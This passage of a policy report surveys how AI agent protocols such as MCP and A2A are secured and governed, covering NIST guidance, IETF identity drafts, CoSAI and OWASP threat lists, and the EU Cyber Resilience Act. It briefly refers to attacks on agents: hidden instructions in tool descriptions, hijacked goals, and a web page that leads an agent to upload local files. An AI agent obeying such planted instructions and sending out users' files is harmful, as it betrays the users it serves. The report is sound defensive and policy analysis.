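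NIST's August post *Back to the Future* is more doubtful about asking the user to approve each action. It warns that constant questions from an agent train people to click "allow" without thinking. It suggests "flight plans" instead, in which the user approves a set of actions beforehand. A plan to summarise a web page would not include uploading a local file, so the host could refuse the upload without another prompt. The drawback is that an agent often discovers what it needs to do only after it starts.

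In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. These are advice for organisations that issue or accept tokens, and they apply to agents as well as people.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* could have more force, because federal agencies have to choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, and the project proposes one for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far it has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. Anyone can comment by email or join the project's Slack channel. Once the agent overlays exist, agencies could write them into contracts, and companies would then have to meet them to sell to the government.

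### IETF drafts on identity and delegation

The IETF's most useful work for agents extends OAuth and other identity standards that programs already use. NIST's August post points to several examples.

DPoP is already a published standard. It ties an access token to a secret key that the client keeps. The client signs each request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token from a log can't use it.

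Transaction Tokens are still a draft in the OAuth working group. When a request passes through several programs, each receives a short-lived signed token that records who started the request and what it is for. Lotfi and colleagues proposed a similar fix for A2A, because the protocol loses a user's identity along a chain of agents. However, the draft is designed for programs within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems, and the A2A flaw is most dangerous when the agents belong to different companies.

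The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, another draft from the same group, lets a company's login service issue a statement identifying an employee to other services. The employee's AI assistant presents this statement to another service's authorization server and receives an access token. The company's administrators can decide which services the assistant may reach, instead of leaving each employee to approve connections. MCP has an optional extension based on this draft, so developers may have to change their code if the group revises it. A separate IETF group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on how programs prove their identity to one another across systems.

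Work on agent communication itself began with drafts by individuals. In May 2025 Jonathan Rosenberg and Cullen Jennings posted an Internet-Draft with a framework of use cases and requirements for agent protocols. Internet-Drafts have no official standing unless a working group adopts them. Outsiders can comment on all of this work through the IETF's public mailing lists. Even a finished standard isn't binding until a product or another specification adopts it, which is why the `iss` check existed for more than four years before MCP required it.

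### Guidance from CoSAI and OWASP

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group under the standards body OASIS. Its board approved a paper on MCP security on 8 January 2026, although the document is still labelled "Draft". The paper sorts 34 numbered threats into twelve categories and matches each category with controls. CoSAI classes only seven of the threats, such as hidden instructions in tool descriptions, as specific to MCP. It classes another eight as known problems that MCP changes or makes worse, and the remaining 19 as conventional.

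That breakdown is useful to operators because most of the work can start with ordinary security staff and tools. But the paper analyses the June and November 2025 versions of MCP, and some of its advice on sessions no longer applies to the July 2026 version. It also recommends improvements to the protocol, which the maintainers don't have to adopt. CoSAI works with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on its recommendations, which makes the recommendations more practical but less independent. Outsiders can raise issues in CoSAI's public repositories.

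OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of common web security flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks listed include hijacked goals, misused tools, unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents. Volunteers write OWASP's guidance, and anyone can contribute without paying for membership. The list gives developers and buyers common terms for the risks, but it isn't a test, and OWASP doesn't certify companies' claims to have addressed all ten. The web page attack could succeed against a product whose developers had considered every item.

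### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It became law in 2024. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on the market. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act treats manufacturers, who sell products under their own name, differently from open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation that provides long-term support for open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The Linux Foundation probably fits this description for MCP.

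| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | Must report it | Must report it, to the extent that the steward takes part in development |
| Security of the software | Must meet the Act's requirements and handle vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years | Must have a documented security policy and encourage voluntary reports |
| Start | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 11 December 2027, on a plain reading of the Act |
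| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The article that gives stewards their duties is not among those that apply early, so these duties start when the Act takes general effect. A volunteer who publishes an MCP server and earns nothing from it is generally outside the Act.

A hypothetical company in Ghent sells a desktop assistant for accountants, built on MCP's Python SDK. It never installed the September 2026 fix for the flaw that sends login credentials to a hostile server. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers find reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw against a customer.

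1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the company must send an early warning through the EU's reporting platform. It goes to the national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send a fuller notification that describes the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
3. The company releases a repaired version on Friday 15 January. Its final report, with the severity and impact of the flaw, is due 14 days later, on 29 January.

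The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. It can't pass these duties to the SDK's maintainers, because the accountants bought the company's product. On the reading above, if the maintainers learned of the attack in January 2027, the Act would not yet require them to report it.

The Act requires a report only when someone has exploited a flaw, so the publication of the SDK advisory in September did not by itself start the reporting deadline. The Act also doesn't yet require the company to install the fix. From December 2027, manufacturers must check the components they build into their products and deal with vulnerabilities without delay. If they find a flaw in a component, such as an MCP SDK, they must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they write. Reporting such a flaw to the maintainer is currently only a professional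 norm.

The Act regulates products, not specifications, so it doesn't require anyone to add a missing rule to MCP or A2A. But a manufacturer can't excuse an insecure product by showing that it followed the protocol. From December 2027, products must also have secure default settings, which could matter in the dispute over local commands. A commercial product that let strangers choose which program to run would be hard to justify under that requirement, even if the SDK behaved as its maintainers intended.

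In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the draft Act's 24-hour reporting deadline. They argued that governments would accumulate unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse or attackers could steal. Under the final Act, the national team that receives a report can, on security grounds, delay sharing it with other countries. This reduces the number of people who know about the flaw, but the first government may still learn of it before a patch exists.

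### Speed, openness and force

| Route | Speed | Who can take part | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP proposal | A regular release every six months | Anyone can comment, eight people vote | Defines what conforms, with no penalty for ignoring it |
| IETF standard | Often several years | Anyone, through public mailing lists | None until a product or specification adopts it |
| NIST guidance | Months for principles, longer for a full guide | Anyone can comment, NIST decides | Voluntary, but agencies can require it of suppliers |
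| CoSAI and OWASP | Months | Open to outside contributors | Advice only |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Four years from proposal to first reporting duties | Public consultation, then EU lawmakers | Fines and removal of products from the market |

The fast routes have little force. MCP's maintainers could add a consent rule in the next release, but they could not punish a host that ignored it. The EU can punish the host's maker, but it took four years to write its first rules and start applying them. The routes work best together, because a regulator needs a precise definition of secure behaviour and a clear MUST in the specification would provide one. Without that, a manufacturer and a regulator would have to argue over whether a host should have stopped the web page attack.

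Large customers can act sooner than regulators. A bank could require in its contracts, starting this month, that any host it buys not send out local files without approval. That would protect the bank, but a small firm that buys the same product on standard terms lacks the bargaining power to demand this.

### Who pays for review

The maintainers' employers pay for most of the routine work of reviewing agent protocols, because the eight people who vote on MCP's proposals all work at companies that use it. No single fund pays for the review. The project gets experienced engineers at no cost, but Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Google pay the people who judge changes to those companies' own products.

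Security companies pay for much of the outside testing. OX Security, Akamai, Cycode and Mindgard, which all sell security products or services, have examined MCP. They have found real flaws, but they have more reason to look for a dramatic attack than to check every sentence of a specification or confirm that an earlier fix still works.

Public money also supports some of this work. NIST's staff develop security evaluations for agents, and the US National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols, through a programme called Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems. NIST mentions the programme but doesn't say how much goes to agent protocols. Universities have contributed formal analyses. A2ABreak showed that the computing for a formal analysis can be cheap, though the researchers' time costs far more.

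The Agentic AI Foundation could pay for independent audits. At the listed rate, its eight platinum members alone contribute $2.8 million in dues. The foundation offers them board seats, keynote speeches and up to six blog posts a year, but its price list doesn't show how much of their money goes to security review. An audit would be most useful if the foundation chose reviewers with no ties to the maintainers' employers and let them publish everything they found, including objections the maintainers rejected.
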